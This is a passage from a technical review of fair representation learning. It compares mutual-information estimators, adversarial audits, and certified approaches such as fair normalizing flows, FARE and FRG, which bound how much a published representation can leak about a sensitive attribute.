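With a weight of 2, training allows half a bit of leakage in exchange for one more bit of information about people within each group. This may be worthwhile for accuracy, but it means a low training loss no longer implies low leakage. The theorem linking leakage to parity still holds because it concerns I(Z;S) itself. To apply the theorem, an owner can train with a weight of 2 and then calculate R − C on held-out data using the same networks.

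### What the scores on Adult measure

Gupta and colleagues summarise each method by a single score. On Adult, the contrastive method scores 0.307, Song and colleagues' method scores 0.251, and LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, scores 0.155. To calculate these scores, Gupta and colleagues trained each method with many penalty settings. For each resulting encoder, they trained an income classifier five times on the standardised representation and recorded the average accuracy and largest parity gap across the five runs.

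They then measured how far each method could exceed the accuracy of a trivial baseline at every permitted gap, up to the gap in the true labels. The score is the total of these gains over all those gaps, divided by the same total for an ideal predictor that knows every true label and changes as few as possible to stay within the permitted gap. The contrastive method scored 0.307, so its total gain was about 31% of the ideal predictor's.

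The score measures the decisions of income classifiers. It does not measure I(Z;S), or the gap that a vendor could produce by trying to discriminate. It also depends on the classifier:

| Method | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.309 | 0.327 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.303 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.221 | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
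| Reconstruction | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.166 |
| LAFTR | 0.235 | 0.264 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.089 |

LAFTR's score falls by almost two thirds from the support vector machine to the random forest, which is consistent with the encoder keeping information that its adversary failed to detect. The contrastive method's score also falls somewhat with two hidden layers, but it is still the best in every column.

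The contrastive method and Song and colleagues' method also had more settings, about 30 each compared with 10 for LAFTR, which gave them more chances to fill in the curve. The number of settings is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Adversarial Forgetting had 90 and scored only 0.087.

### The log N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a lower bound on mutual information calculated from N samples can't be much larger than log N if it has to hold with high confidence for every possible distribution.

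A version of the birthday problem shows why. Suppose an owner draws N records and no two are alike. The records may come from a continuous distribution, where the information between a record and its representation can be unlimited, or from a list of N² equally common records, where it can't exceed 2 log N. Drawing N records from such a list produces no repeats about 61% of the time, so the owner can't rule out the list, and a lower bound above 2 log N would be wrong far too often.

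This limit does not matter for I(Z;S) when S is binary, because a binary attribute carries at most 1 bit, which is well below the limit even with only a thousand records. The obstacles to a direct estimate in this case are the weak adversaries and sampling errors described earlier.

The limit does matter for I(Z;X|S), because a representation can carry a lot of information about a record. With Adult's 45,222 records, 2 log N is about 31 bits. If Z carries 50 bits about X and nothing about S, R is at least 50 and a reliable C is at most about 31. The upper bound on the leakage is then at least about 19 bits, even though the attribute has only one bit. A contrastive estimate that compares 128 representations can't give a C above 7 bits. Reconstruction has a similar problem, because it needs a lower bound on H(X|S), and McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit for entropy.

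The decomposition is therefore useful only for encoders that store few bits about each person. Penalising R pushes the encoder to store fewer. The decomposition does not work for a deterministic encoder with continuous output, because both I(Z;X) and I(Z;X|S) are usually infinite.

The estimate must also be precise. To rule out a parity gap of 0.1, R − C must be below about 0.007 bits, even if R and C are several bits each. A prior that differs from the true distribution of Z by 0.05 bits, or a network that misses 0.05 bits within the groups, is enough to prevent this.

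### Estimators that train a maximising network

MINE, or mutual information neural estimation, is a widely used estimator that Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a network T to make the right-hand side of this inequality as large as possible:

I(Z;S) ≥ E[T(Z,S)] − log E′[e^T(Z,S)]

E averages over pairs of Z and S from the same person, while E′ averages over pairs from different, randomly chosen people. The inequality holds for every T, and the best possible T makes the two sides equal.

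The adversary's surrogate is the special case T(z,s) = log (r(s|z)/p(s)), where r(s|z) is the adversary's predicted probability of group s and p(s) is that group's share. E[T] then equals the surrogate, H(S) − L(r). The average of e^T over mismatched pairs equals the average of Σ r(s|z), which is 1, so the logarithm is zero. A more flexible T can give a tighter bound than the adversary, but it is still a lower bound, and an encoder that minimises it is still trained against a network that maximises it.

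It can fail in the same way on the xor encoder. If T is linear in z for each group, it has the same average over real and mismatched pairs, because neither coordinate of Z alone is related to S. The logarithm of the average of e^T is never below the average of T, so the estimate can't exceed zero, although the leakage is 1 bit.

Methods based on Rényi's maximal correlation have the same problem. This quantity is the highest correlation that any function of Z can have with any function of S, and it is zero only if Z and S are independent. In practice, a network has to search for the function of Z, and the function it finds gives a lower bound on the maximal correlation. On the xor encoder's output, a linear function of Z has zero correlation with S, although the true maximum is 1.

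*FairEnc* objects to MINE and to contrastive estimates of I(Z;S) because they are lower bounds, but whether a lower bound is a problem depends on where it appears in the loss. Gupta and colleagues note that estimators such as MINE could also be used in their framework. If they are used for I(Z;X|S), which enters with a minus sign, an underestimate errs on the safe side by making the leakage look too high.

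### CLUB and its learned version

CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, comes from Cheng and colleagues (2020). In the form that Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, use for comparison, it is

CLUB = E[log p(S|Z)] − E′[log p(S|Z)]

CLUB is the average log-probability that the true posterior p(s|z) gives to people's groups based on their own representations, minus the average based on the representations of randomly chosen people. This difference exceeds I(Z;S) by the divergence D(p(z)p(s) ‖ p(z,s)), so CLUB is an upper bound. It is about twice I(Z;S) when the representation reveals little about S, and infinite when the representation reveals S completely.

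The true posterior is unknown, so the learned version substitutes a classifier r. Subtracting I(Z;S) and collecting terms gives

learned CLUB − I(Z;S) = D(p(z)p(s) ‖ p(z)r(s|z)) − D(p(z,s) ‖ p(z)r(s|z))

The last divergence is the adversary's gap. The learned version is an upper bound only if this gap is no larger than the other divergence, which measures how far the classifier's predictions are from treating Z and S as independent. A classifier that has learned too little does not meet this condition.

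In the one-bit example, which leaks 0.28 bits, the learned version equals 0.3 · log₂(r/(1 − r)), where r is the forecast probability of a match.

| Forecast probability of a match | Adversary's surrogate (bits) | Learned CLUB (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 99% | −0.34 | 1.99 |

The learned version is an upper bound only if the forecast is at least 65.5%. With the xor encoder and a logistic regression, the forecast is 50% for everyone and the estimate is zero. An encoder can also defeat a fixed classifier by swapping 0 and 1, which changes the estimate from 0.60 to −0.60 bits. So the learned version can fail when the adversary fails, although it gives a useful safety margin when the classifier is nearly right.

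### Estimating the gap with a second classifier

Colombo and colleagues try to correct the classifier's error directly. With r̄(s) for the classifier's average forecast for group s, their upper bound is

I(Z;S) ≤ E[−log r̄(S)] + E[log r(S|Z)] + D(p(z,s) ‖ p(z)r(s|z))

If the average forecast matches the true group shares, the first two terms add up to the adversary's surrogate. The last term is the gap between that surrogate and I(Z;S), so the right-hand side equals I(Z;S). Any mismatch in the shares makes the right-hand side larger. Adversarial training uses the same identity but leaves out the last term.

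The difficulty is now in estimating the gap. Colombo and colleagues train a second classifier, the critic, to distinguish real pairs of Z and S from pairs in which r has supplied the group. They use the critic's output to calculate the ratio between the true posterior and r, then calculate the gap from that ratio. If the critic can't tell the pairs apart, the estimated gap is zero and the method reduces to the ordinary surrogate. With the xor encoder, a logistic r and a critic that misses the same pattern, the estimate is again zero. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated versions "may not be strict bounds" and call them surrogates.

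A second version replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α above 1, which is never smaller than the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the one-bit example with a 60% forecast and α = 1.5, an exact critic would give 0.33 bits instead of 0.28. The excess provides some protection against a critic that underestimates the gap, but not against one that detects no gap.

They tested both versions on the Twitter data that Elazar and Goldberg used, with race as the sensitive attribute. Both versions reduced a newly trained attacker's accuracy to chance and lowered accuracy on the main task by about 5%. On mention detection, learned CLUB gave only two outcomes. With a small penalty weight, the attacker's accuracy stayed around 60% and the main task lost almost no accuracy. With a larger weight, the attacker's accuracy fell to about 50%, but few features useful for the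 main task remained.

The adversarial encoder broke down at penalty weights above 5, because the encoder can raise the log-loss it maximises without limit. In a text-generation test with five restaurant categories, it broke down at a weight of 0.01. The new surrogates gave steadier control in these tests. The evidence about leakage is weaker, because it rests on newly trained classifiers failing to detect it, and earlier experiments showed that such classifiers can miss a lot.

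### Calculating information from counts

Quantised networks such as BinaryMI use neurons that output 0 or 1, so the owner can calculate mutual information from counts, without a bound. For each neuron, the owner needs only the share of each group for which the neuron outputs 1.

Joint counts for the whole layer are harder, since 30 such neurons have about a billion possible outputs. Adding up the information neuron by neuron takes little computation, but the sum can be too low or too high. The sum is zero for the xor encoder's two outputs and 2 bits for two neurons that both output S, although the leakage is 1 bit in each case. The sum is an upper bound if the neurons are independent within each group, but training doesn't guarantee that. BinaryMI's good results against automated attackers suggest that the problem was limited on the datasets tested.

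*FairEnc* estimates mutual information from approximate counts. Its image encoder learns a dictionary of 64 vectors and gives each image weights based on its distance from each vector. The method averages these weights within each demographic group to get a distribution over the dictionary for that group, then calculates mutual information directly from these distributions.

The researchers compared this estimate with learned CLUB in an ablation with three random seeds. All results except the diagnostic AUROC are averages over race, gender, ethnicity and language. Standard deviations follow the ± signs.

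| Estimator | Parity gap (percentage points) | Equalised-odds gap (percentage points) | AUROC for glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned CLUB | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 11.8 ± 6.5 | 0.731 ± 0.012 |
| Dictionary | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 0.740 ± 0.030 |

The parity gaps differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so three seeds aren't enough to show that the dictionary is better. Both versions also kept the adversary. In another ablation, the dictionary estimate and the adversary were used separately, each with the method's text loss. Their parity gaps were 6.4 and 7.0 points, with standard deviations of about 2, so there was no clear difference between them.

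Apart from sampling error, the dictionary estimate is a lower bound on the information that Z contains about S. *FairEnc* criticises MINE for this property but does not discuss it as a theoretical weakness of the dictionary estimate. The estimate measures the information about S in a dictionary entry drawn at random according to an image's weights. The draw is a noisy summary of Z, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more information about S than Z does. For example, if Z is 0.001·S and the dictionary contains the values 0 and 1, the weights hardly differ between the groups. The estimate is then less than a millionth of a bit, although the leakage is 1 bit if the groups are equal in size.

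### Counting a model's predictions

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* applies counting to predictions, which take far fewer values than representations. It penalises I(Ŷ;S|Y), the information that a prediction reveals about the group when the true label is known. This is zero exactly when the model satisfies equalised odds. For each batch, the method:

1. separates people by their true label,
2. averages the model's predicted probabilities within each group,
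3. measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each group's average from the average for everyone with that label, and
4. averages these divergences, weighted by the number of people.

No second network is involved. If the model makes definite predictions, sampling error makes this estimate too high on average, by about

k_Y (k_Ŷ − 1)(k_S − 1) / (2n) nats

for n people, where each k is the number of values that a variable can take. With two values each and 1,000 people, the excess is about 0.0014 bits. With 20 occupations, nine racial groups and 4,096 people, it is about 0.54 bits. The formula does not apply exactly to the averaged probabilities that the method uses in training, which vary less than definite predictions.

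But averaging probabilities can hide information. Suppose that, among people with the same label, a model gives everyone in one group a probability of 50.1% and everyone in another group of the same size 49.9%. The estimate is about 0.000003 bits, but a lender with a threshold of 50% would approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

The paper compares the method with adversarial training and several other baselines. The table gives each method's best average accuracy and AUROC with an equalised-odds gap of at most 0.01, when the model sampled its predictions from its probabilities. The best accuracy and the best AUROC can come from different penalty settings.

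| Dataset | Direct estimate: accuracy, AUROC | Adversary: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 68.0%, 0.793 | 72.5%, 0.599 |
| COMPAS | 54.6%, 0.697 | 50.0%, 0.500 |
| Bank marketing | 83.0%, 0.880 | 88.1%, 0.518 |

The adversary's higher accuracy on two of the datasets is misleading. An AUROC of 0.518 means the model's scores barely separated customers who signed up from those who didn't, so it must have reached 88.1% accuracy mostly by predicting the more common outcome. Training with the direct estimate preserved far more of the model's ability to rank customers by how likely they were to sign up.

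The direct method's advantage was smaller in other comparisons. With definite predictions on Adult, no setting of the direct method brought the gap below 0.01, but the adversary did. When the gap was limited to 0.05, the direct method's accuracy was 79.1% and the adversary's was 74.6%, but two other baselines came within a quarter of a percentage point of the direct method. On a larger census dataset of 575,989 people, an adversary that also received the true label was a strong competitor.

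The direct estimate suits an organisation that controls the final classifier, but it does not help an owner who publishes Z, because a classifier can make fair predictions from a representation that still contains information about the sensitive attribute.

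## What a failed attack shows and what a certificate adds

An owner who publishes Z is responsible for what future classifiers can infer from it, including ones nobody has trained yet. The usual evidence is an attack on the finished representation. If an attacker predicts S from Z for people it has never seen, then Z leaks information about S, whatever the attacker's architecture or training. A failed attack shows only that this attacker, with this preprocessing and this much data, could not predict S. Each attacker's log-loss gives a lower bound on I(Z;S), so even many attacks with bounds near zero don't show that I(Z;S) is small.

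In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) measured how misleading a failed attack can be. They trained LAFTR on Adult against a network with one hidden layer of 8 units. Attackers of that size recovered gender with 72.05% accuracy, but an attacker with three layers of 200 units reached 84.58%. With the maximum-entropy method, attackers from the training family scored 50.00%, which is chance and would have looked like perfect protection. Simple preprocessing raised the score to 85.18%.

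Even a successful attack proves leakage only in the population its test subjects came from. For example, Barrett and colleagues' attackers did better than chance on new PAN16 authors but mostly failed on other collections.

### Why accuracy can hide leakage

Suppose that 70% of people belong to group 1 and that Z is a single bit.

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all people | 2/3 | 1/3 |
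| Share of these people who are in group 1 | 60% | 90% |
| Share of group 1 with this value | 57% | 43% |
| Share of group 0 with this value | 89% | 11% |

Group 1 is the better guess for both values of Z, so the most accurate attacker assigns everyone to it and is right 70% of the time, the same as without Z. But Z reduces the entropy of S from 0.881 bits to 0.804 bits, so it leaks about 0.078 bits. A lender who approves everyone with Z = 1 approves 43% of group 1 and 11% of group 0, for a parity gap of 0.32.

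A common correction is balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's accuracy in the two groups. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) uses it to test whether frozen audio representations reveal a speaker's gender, although the paper defines leakage as I(Z;S). Balanced accuracy bears directly on fairness, because a lender that used the attacker's guesses as decisions would have a parity gap of 2b − 1, where b is the balanced accuracy. In the example, guessing group 1 only when Z = 1 gives a balanced accuracy of 66%, which corresponds to the gap of 0.32, but an ordinary accuracy of only 57%.

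An attacker scored on balanced accuracy but trained for ordinary accuracy will still predict group 1 for everyone and score 50%. To find the largest gap, it has to predict group 1 whenever its forecast probability of group 1 exceeds 70% rather than 50%, because 70% is the group's share of the population. Log-loss avoids this problem because it scores the forecast probabilities directly.

### An audit that can prove leakage

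The failures of earlier evaluations suggest the following procedure:

1. Freeze the encoder and attack exactly what the owner will publish, after any rounding or added noise.
2. Take people whom the encoder's training did not use, and divide them into sets for training attackers, choosing among them and testing the chosen one. Keep all of one person's records in the same set.
3. Train new attackers from several families, such as logistic regression, neural networks, support vector machines, nearest neighbours and tree ensembles. Let each one rescale columns, multiply them together or reduce their number. Automated machine learning, which Cerrato and colleagues used, can do much of this search.
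4. Use the second set to choose the attacker with the lowest log-loss, and separately the decision threshold with the largest parity gap.
5. Calculate both scores on the third set, with confidence intervals.

The second and third sets must be separate because, even if fifty attackers are all useless, the best of them will look slightly useful on the data used to select it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* follows this pattern on a small scale, training a logistic regression and a neural network, averaging the network's results over three random seeds, and selecting the better attacker on validation data.

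It also runs a second kind of attacker that receives both the representation and the label recipients want to predict. This can expose leakage that the first kind can't detect. For example, if Z is a coin toss and the label is Z xor S, Z alone reveals nothing about S, but Z and the label together determine it. An owner who promises equalised odds needs this second test.

With 2,000 test people, an ideal attacker on the 70/30 example would estimate the leakage at 0.078 bits, with a standard error of about 0.010. The owner could then say with 95% confidence that Z leaks at least 0.062 bits, and that some decision rule has a parity gap of at least 0.29. Those findings help an owner decide whether to reject an encoder. If the attack finds nothing, the interval describes only the chosen attacker, and even a very large test set would narrow it without showing whether a better attacker could find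 a leak.

An upper limit on the parity gap must hold for every function of Z. The largest gap equals the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, so the owner could calculate the limit from those two distributions. Nobody knows them for an ordinary neural encoder, but two methods restrict the encoder so that they can be calculated.

### Encoders with known densities

A normalizing flow is a neural network that is invertible by design and whose local stretching is easy to calculate. If the owner knows the density of X, the flow gives the density of its output. Fair normalizing flows, or FNF, use one flow for each group. If f_s is the flow for group s and p_s is the density of that group's records, the density of the output is

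p_s(f_s⁻¹(z)) · |det ∂f_s⁻¹(z)/∂z|

The determinant corrects for stretching. Suppose X is a single number, normally distributed in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group 0 and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in group 1. The flow for group 0 leaves x unchanged, and the flow for group 1 outputs (x − 2)/2. Z then has a standard normal distribution in both groups. A person with z = 1 could be from group 0 with x = 1 or from group 1 with x = 4, and z gives no information about which.

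Cerrato and colleagues' theorem, that one-to-one layers remove no information about S, does not apply here. Each flow is one-to-one, but the two together send different records to the same z. The drawback is that the owner must know a person's group to encode their record, which may be impossible for new loan applicants.

Since both output densities are available, the owner can build the best possible attacker, which guesses the group with the higher density at z. The owner draws samples from each density, runs this attacker and measures how much its guesses differ between the groups. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded values can stray from its expected value, so the sampling error shrinks predictably as the number of samples grows. With Balunović and colleagues' formula, about 87,000 samples per group bring the error below 0.01 with 95% confidence. Drawing that many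 samples from a density model takes little compute.

The training minimises the task loss together with the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the two groups' output densities, one in each direction, without an adversary. The squared total variation distance between the densities is at most a quarter of that sum, so a small sum guarantees a small parity gap.

Categorical data has an exact solution that doesn't need a neural network. The owner ranks the possible records by probability in each group and pairs records of equal rank between the groups. If three records have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in group 0 and 20%, 45% and 35% in group 1, the total variation distance is 0.30 before pairing. Pairing 50% with 45%, 30% with 35% and 20% with 20% reduces it to 0.05. But pairing by rank can merge people with different labels, so the method can also pair records only within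 the same predicted label. It can then choose between the two pairings at random to trade accuracy against fairness.

Balunović and colleagues compared FNF with adversarial training on a problem they built to have a known solution. Group 0 forms two clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 forms two around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is 1 if a person's two coordinates have the same sign. One solution is to reverse both signs for everyone in group 1, which makes the groups' distributions identical while the sign of the first output coordinate still predicts the label almost perfectly. Over 100 random seeds, adversarial training rarely found a representation that hid the group, whereas FNF did so reliably.

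On Adult, FNF's limit on any attacker's balanced accuracy was 61.12%, and the attackers trained in the experiments reached 59.56%. The limit implies a parity gap of at most 0.22. FNF predicted income with 84.43% accuracy, compared with about 86% for the three adversarial methods. The loss of accuracy was larger on a dataset of crime rates, where reducing the total variation distance from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered task accuracy from 85% to 69%.

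All these limits hold for the estimated densities of X, not necessarily the true ones. In the example with two normal distributions, suppose the owner estimates the mean of group 1 as 2 when it is really 2.2. The calculated distance between the groups' outputs is then zero, but the true distance is 0.04. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each group's estimated density is within ε/2 of the true one in total variation, the limit is wrong by at most ε. They also say the constants in this theorem are often intractable.

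Balunović and colleagues argue that their density estimates are good enough because trained neural networks stayed below the calculated limit on real data. This is a failed attack, so it cannot establish that the limit holds for every attacker. Testing the attacker that is optimal for the estimated densities would not establish this either, because that attacker may not be optimal for the true densities. They suggest that a regulator could oversee the density estimates. The owner would then share responsibility with the regulator, but estimating the joint density of many columns would be no easier.

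### Encoders with a finite set of cells

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) avoid densities by allowing the encoder only a finite number of outputs. Their method, FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders), trains a decision tree that sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. In one six-cell tree, for example, one cell held all graduates older than 24 who worked in business, science or management. The method grows the tree by favouring splits that separate the labels but leave the groups mixed.

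With k cells, the best attacker's balanced accuracy is a sum:

Σ_i p(i) · max( q_i(0)/(2q(0)), q_i(1)/(2q(1)) )

Here p(i) is the share of people in cell i, q_i(s) is group s's share of that cell, and q(s) is group s's share of the population. For the 70/30 example with two cells, the sum is 2/3 · 0.667 + 1/3 · 0.643, or 0.659, which again gives a parity gap of 0.32. The counts determine the best attacker, so no network has to find it.

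FARE handles the remaining sampling error in three steps. It first uses the training data to bound the groups' shares of the population, with a 0.5% chance of error. It then uses validation data, which the tree has not seen, to bound each group's share of every cell, with a 4% chance of error across all cells. Both steps use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are exact confidence limits for a proportion. Finally, it averages the cell bounds over a test set and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for error in the cells' sizes, with another 0.5% chance of error. The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence for every decision rule that uses only Z.

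The certificate holds for any data distribution and any classifier the vendor uses, but it assumes that the people in the sample are independent draws from the population to which it applies. When Jovanović and colleagues trained on Californian census data from 2015 and evaluated on data from 2016, the results were somewhat worse. The certificate also does not cover vendors who combine Z with other data. For example, if Z is the coin toss A and a vendor already holds A xor S, Z is independent of S, but the vendor can combine the two to recover S.

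On Heritage Health, with age as the sensitive attribute, one FARE representation gave 79.3% task accuracy. The standard classifier had a parity gap of 0.262, and the certified upper bound on the gap was 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half to predict the task label and half to be as unfair as possible. Some had considerably larger gaps than the standard classifier, but all stayed below 0.391.

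An ablation shows how the certificate depends on the number of cells. The fairest setting required at least 1,000 people in each cell and held out half of the training data for validation. The most accurate setting required 10 and held out a tenth.

| Setting | Most cells allowed | Task accuracy | Measured parity gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fairest | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
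| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Most accurate | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Most accurate | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the last row, the classifier's gap is 0.058, but the certificate's upper bound is 0.303. Part of the difference is sampling error, which grows as the cells get smaller. The rest may come from information about the group that the cells contain but the classifier, which was trained to predict income, doesn't use. The difference was larger in one case of transfer to new tasks on Heritage Health, where a classifier with a gap of at most 0.05 used a representation with a certificate of 0.57.

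Restricting the encoder reduced accuracy only slightly on the main tasks, where the best FARE model was within 1.5 percentage points of a classifier on the original data. But the restriction alone does not produce fairness. When Jovanović and colleagues replaced the tree with ordinary clustering, the certificates were valid but much worse, because the clustering did not encourage mixed groups.

### Sixteen cells and 10,000 people

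Suppose an encoder sorts people into 16 equally common cells, independently of their group, and the owner tests it on 5,000 new people from each group. The true leakage is zero. The estimate from the counts is about 0.001 bits on average, by the formula given earlier, and exceeds 0.0018 bits in only about 5% of samples.

Ruling out a parity gap of 0.1 requires leakage below 0.0072 bits. By the usual large-sample approximation, an encoder that leaked 0.0072 bits would give an estimate below 0.006 bits only about 5% of the time. An owner who measures less than 0.006 bits can rule out a gap of 0.1 with roughly 95% confidence, and the encoder in this example would pass easily. No sample size allows the same conclusion with a neural encoder and an adversary.

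The owner can also limit the parity gap directly, without the approximation. The rule that looks most unfair in the sample approves everyone in the cells where group 1 is overrepresented. With 16 cells its measured gap is about 0.031 on average, even though the true gap is zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for sampling error at 95% confidence is

√( (1/5,000 + 1/5,000) · log(20)/2 ) = 0.024

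which gives a certificate of about 0.055.

This is valid even though the owner chose the rule after seeing the data. The rule that is most unfair in the population is unknown, but it does not depend on the sample. With 95% confidence, its measured gap is therefore at most 0.024 below its true gap. The largest measured gap in the sample is at least as large as that rule's measured gap, so adding 0.024 to it gives an upper bound on the true maximum with the same confidence.

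FARE's calculation would give about 0.15 on the same counts, even if the owner knew the groups' population shares exactly. It sets a separate limit for each cell and then adds the limits, as if every cell could reach its limit at the same time. Some of the looseness in FARE's published certificates may therefore come from the calculation rather than the representations.

More cells weaken the certificate because the rule with the largest measured gap can reflect more chance differences between the groups in the sample. With 1,000 cells and the same 10,000 people, that gap is about 0.25 even when the encoder leaks nothing, and the certificate is about 0.28. With a continuous Z, every person has their own cell, so the measured gap is 1 and the certificate is useless.

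The owner must also fix the encoder before looking at the counts. If they test 20 encoders and publish the one with the best certificate, the chance of error is no longer 5%. Dividing the 5% equally among the 20 tests restores the guarantee and only raises the margin from 0.024 to 0.035.

### A guarantee that assumes the best adversary

FARE tells the owner how unfair a finished representation could be. Luo and colleagues want the owner to choose the limit first. Their method, FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), takes a largest permitted parity gap ε and a permitted failure rate δ, and then:

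1. uses 90% of the training data to search for an encoder that preserves as much as possible and seems likely to pass the test,
2. trains a separate adversary on the output of that finished encoder, using the same data,
3. applies the adversary to the remaining 10% and calculates an upper confidence limit on the parity gap of its guesses, using Student's t-test, and
4. publishes the encoder if the limit is at most ε, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

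It doesn't try a second encoder after a failure, because repeated tests on the same people would invalidate the confidence level.

Under the theorem, the probability of publishing an encoder with a gap above ε is at most δ. The theorem assumes that the people are independent draws from one population, and that there are enough of them for the t-test's normal approximation. It also makes the much stronger assumption that the adversary attains the largest parity gap of *any* decision rule based on Z, not just of rules that its architecture can represent. Luo and colleagues state this assumption and approximate the optimal adversary with a trained network.

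With that substitution, the test is a carefully run attack with a confidence interval. It limits only the gap that one network achieves, and the true maximum can be above the interval. If the encoder outputs (A, A xor S) and the adversary is a logistic regression, the adversary forecasts 50% for everyone and makes the same guess each time. The measured gap is then zero with no variation between people, so the t-test's upper limit is also zero. FRG would accept this encoder even though it permits a gap of 1. FRG's actual adversaries are neural networks, which could learn this pattern but may miss others.

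An adversary with perfect forecasts can still miss a parity gap if it converts them into guesses at the wrong threshold. Luo and colleagues prove that the gap equals the absolute covariance between the guess and the group S, divided by the variance of S, so the optimal adversary maximises that covariance. But in practice they train a network to predict S in the usual way. In the 70/30 example, a network that outputs the true posteriors and uses a 50% threshold assigns everyone to group 1, which gives a gap of zero. Comparing the groups' average forecasts instead would give 0.095. Only a threshold between the two posteriors, such as 70%, reveals the true gap of 0.32. The choice of threshold matters on Adult, where the groups are split 67 to 33.

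The experiments used Adult and Heritage Health, both with gender as the sensitive attribute, and Californian census data with five categories of marital status. Luo and colleagues trained each method on 20 randomly drawn training sets, with δ = 0.1. FRG found a solution in at least 90% of runs and kept the measured gaps within ε in at least 90%, including for classifiers trained to predict the sensitive attribute. Most of the six competing methods exceeded ε more often, especially with classifiers trained to predict the sensitive attribute. LAFTR and several others stayed within the limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data.

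These results support the held-out test as a protection against overfitting, but they are weaker evidence for the 10% failure rate. Even if 20 independent runs produced no violations, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The runs also count a violation only if one of the trained classifiers detects it.

FARE also stayed within the limits. Luo and colleagues criticise its certificates because they are often several times larger than ε, and found that FRG usually predicted the main task better, particularly for small ε. The comparison favours FRG because its limit covers one trained adversary, whereas FARE's covers every rule. Very strict limits can also make FRG fail or predict poorly. With ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01 on Adult, it found no solution unless its search aimed for a wider safety margin than the test required. With a moderately wider margin, the income classifier's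 AUROC was 0.59, and with a still wider one it fell to 0.50, which is chance level.

A variant called FRG-MI removes the assumption about the adversary by applying the held-out test to Song and colleagues' upper bound on I(Z;S). If the bound is below the information budget for ε, no classifier's gap can exceed ε, even if nobody has trained that classifier. The guarantee still relies on independent sampling and the t-test. FRG-MI found a solution in every run. It produced the Adult results described earlier, where the gaps stayed close to zero but the predictions were worse.

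Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, made this variant their main method and tried to recover the lost performance by enlarging the budget. For a gap of 0.08 on Adult, they raised it to 0.32 nats, based on estimates of how loose the two bounds were. The measured gaps stayed below 0.08 in at least 90% of runs, and predictions were much better. They acknowledge that this gives up the formal guarantee, and the larger budget allows gaps far above 0.08. For example, a single bit that matches gender for 89% of each group leaks 0.31 nats, which is within the budget, but a lender who used it could produce a parity gap of 0.78.
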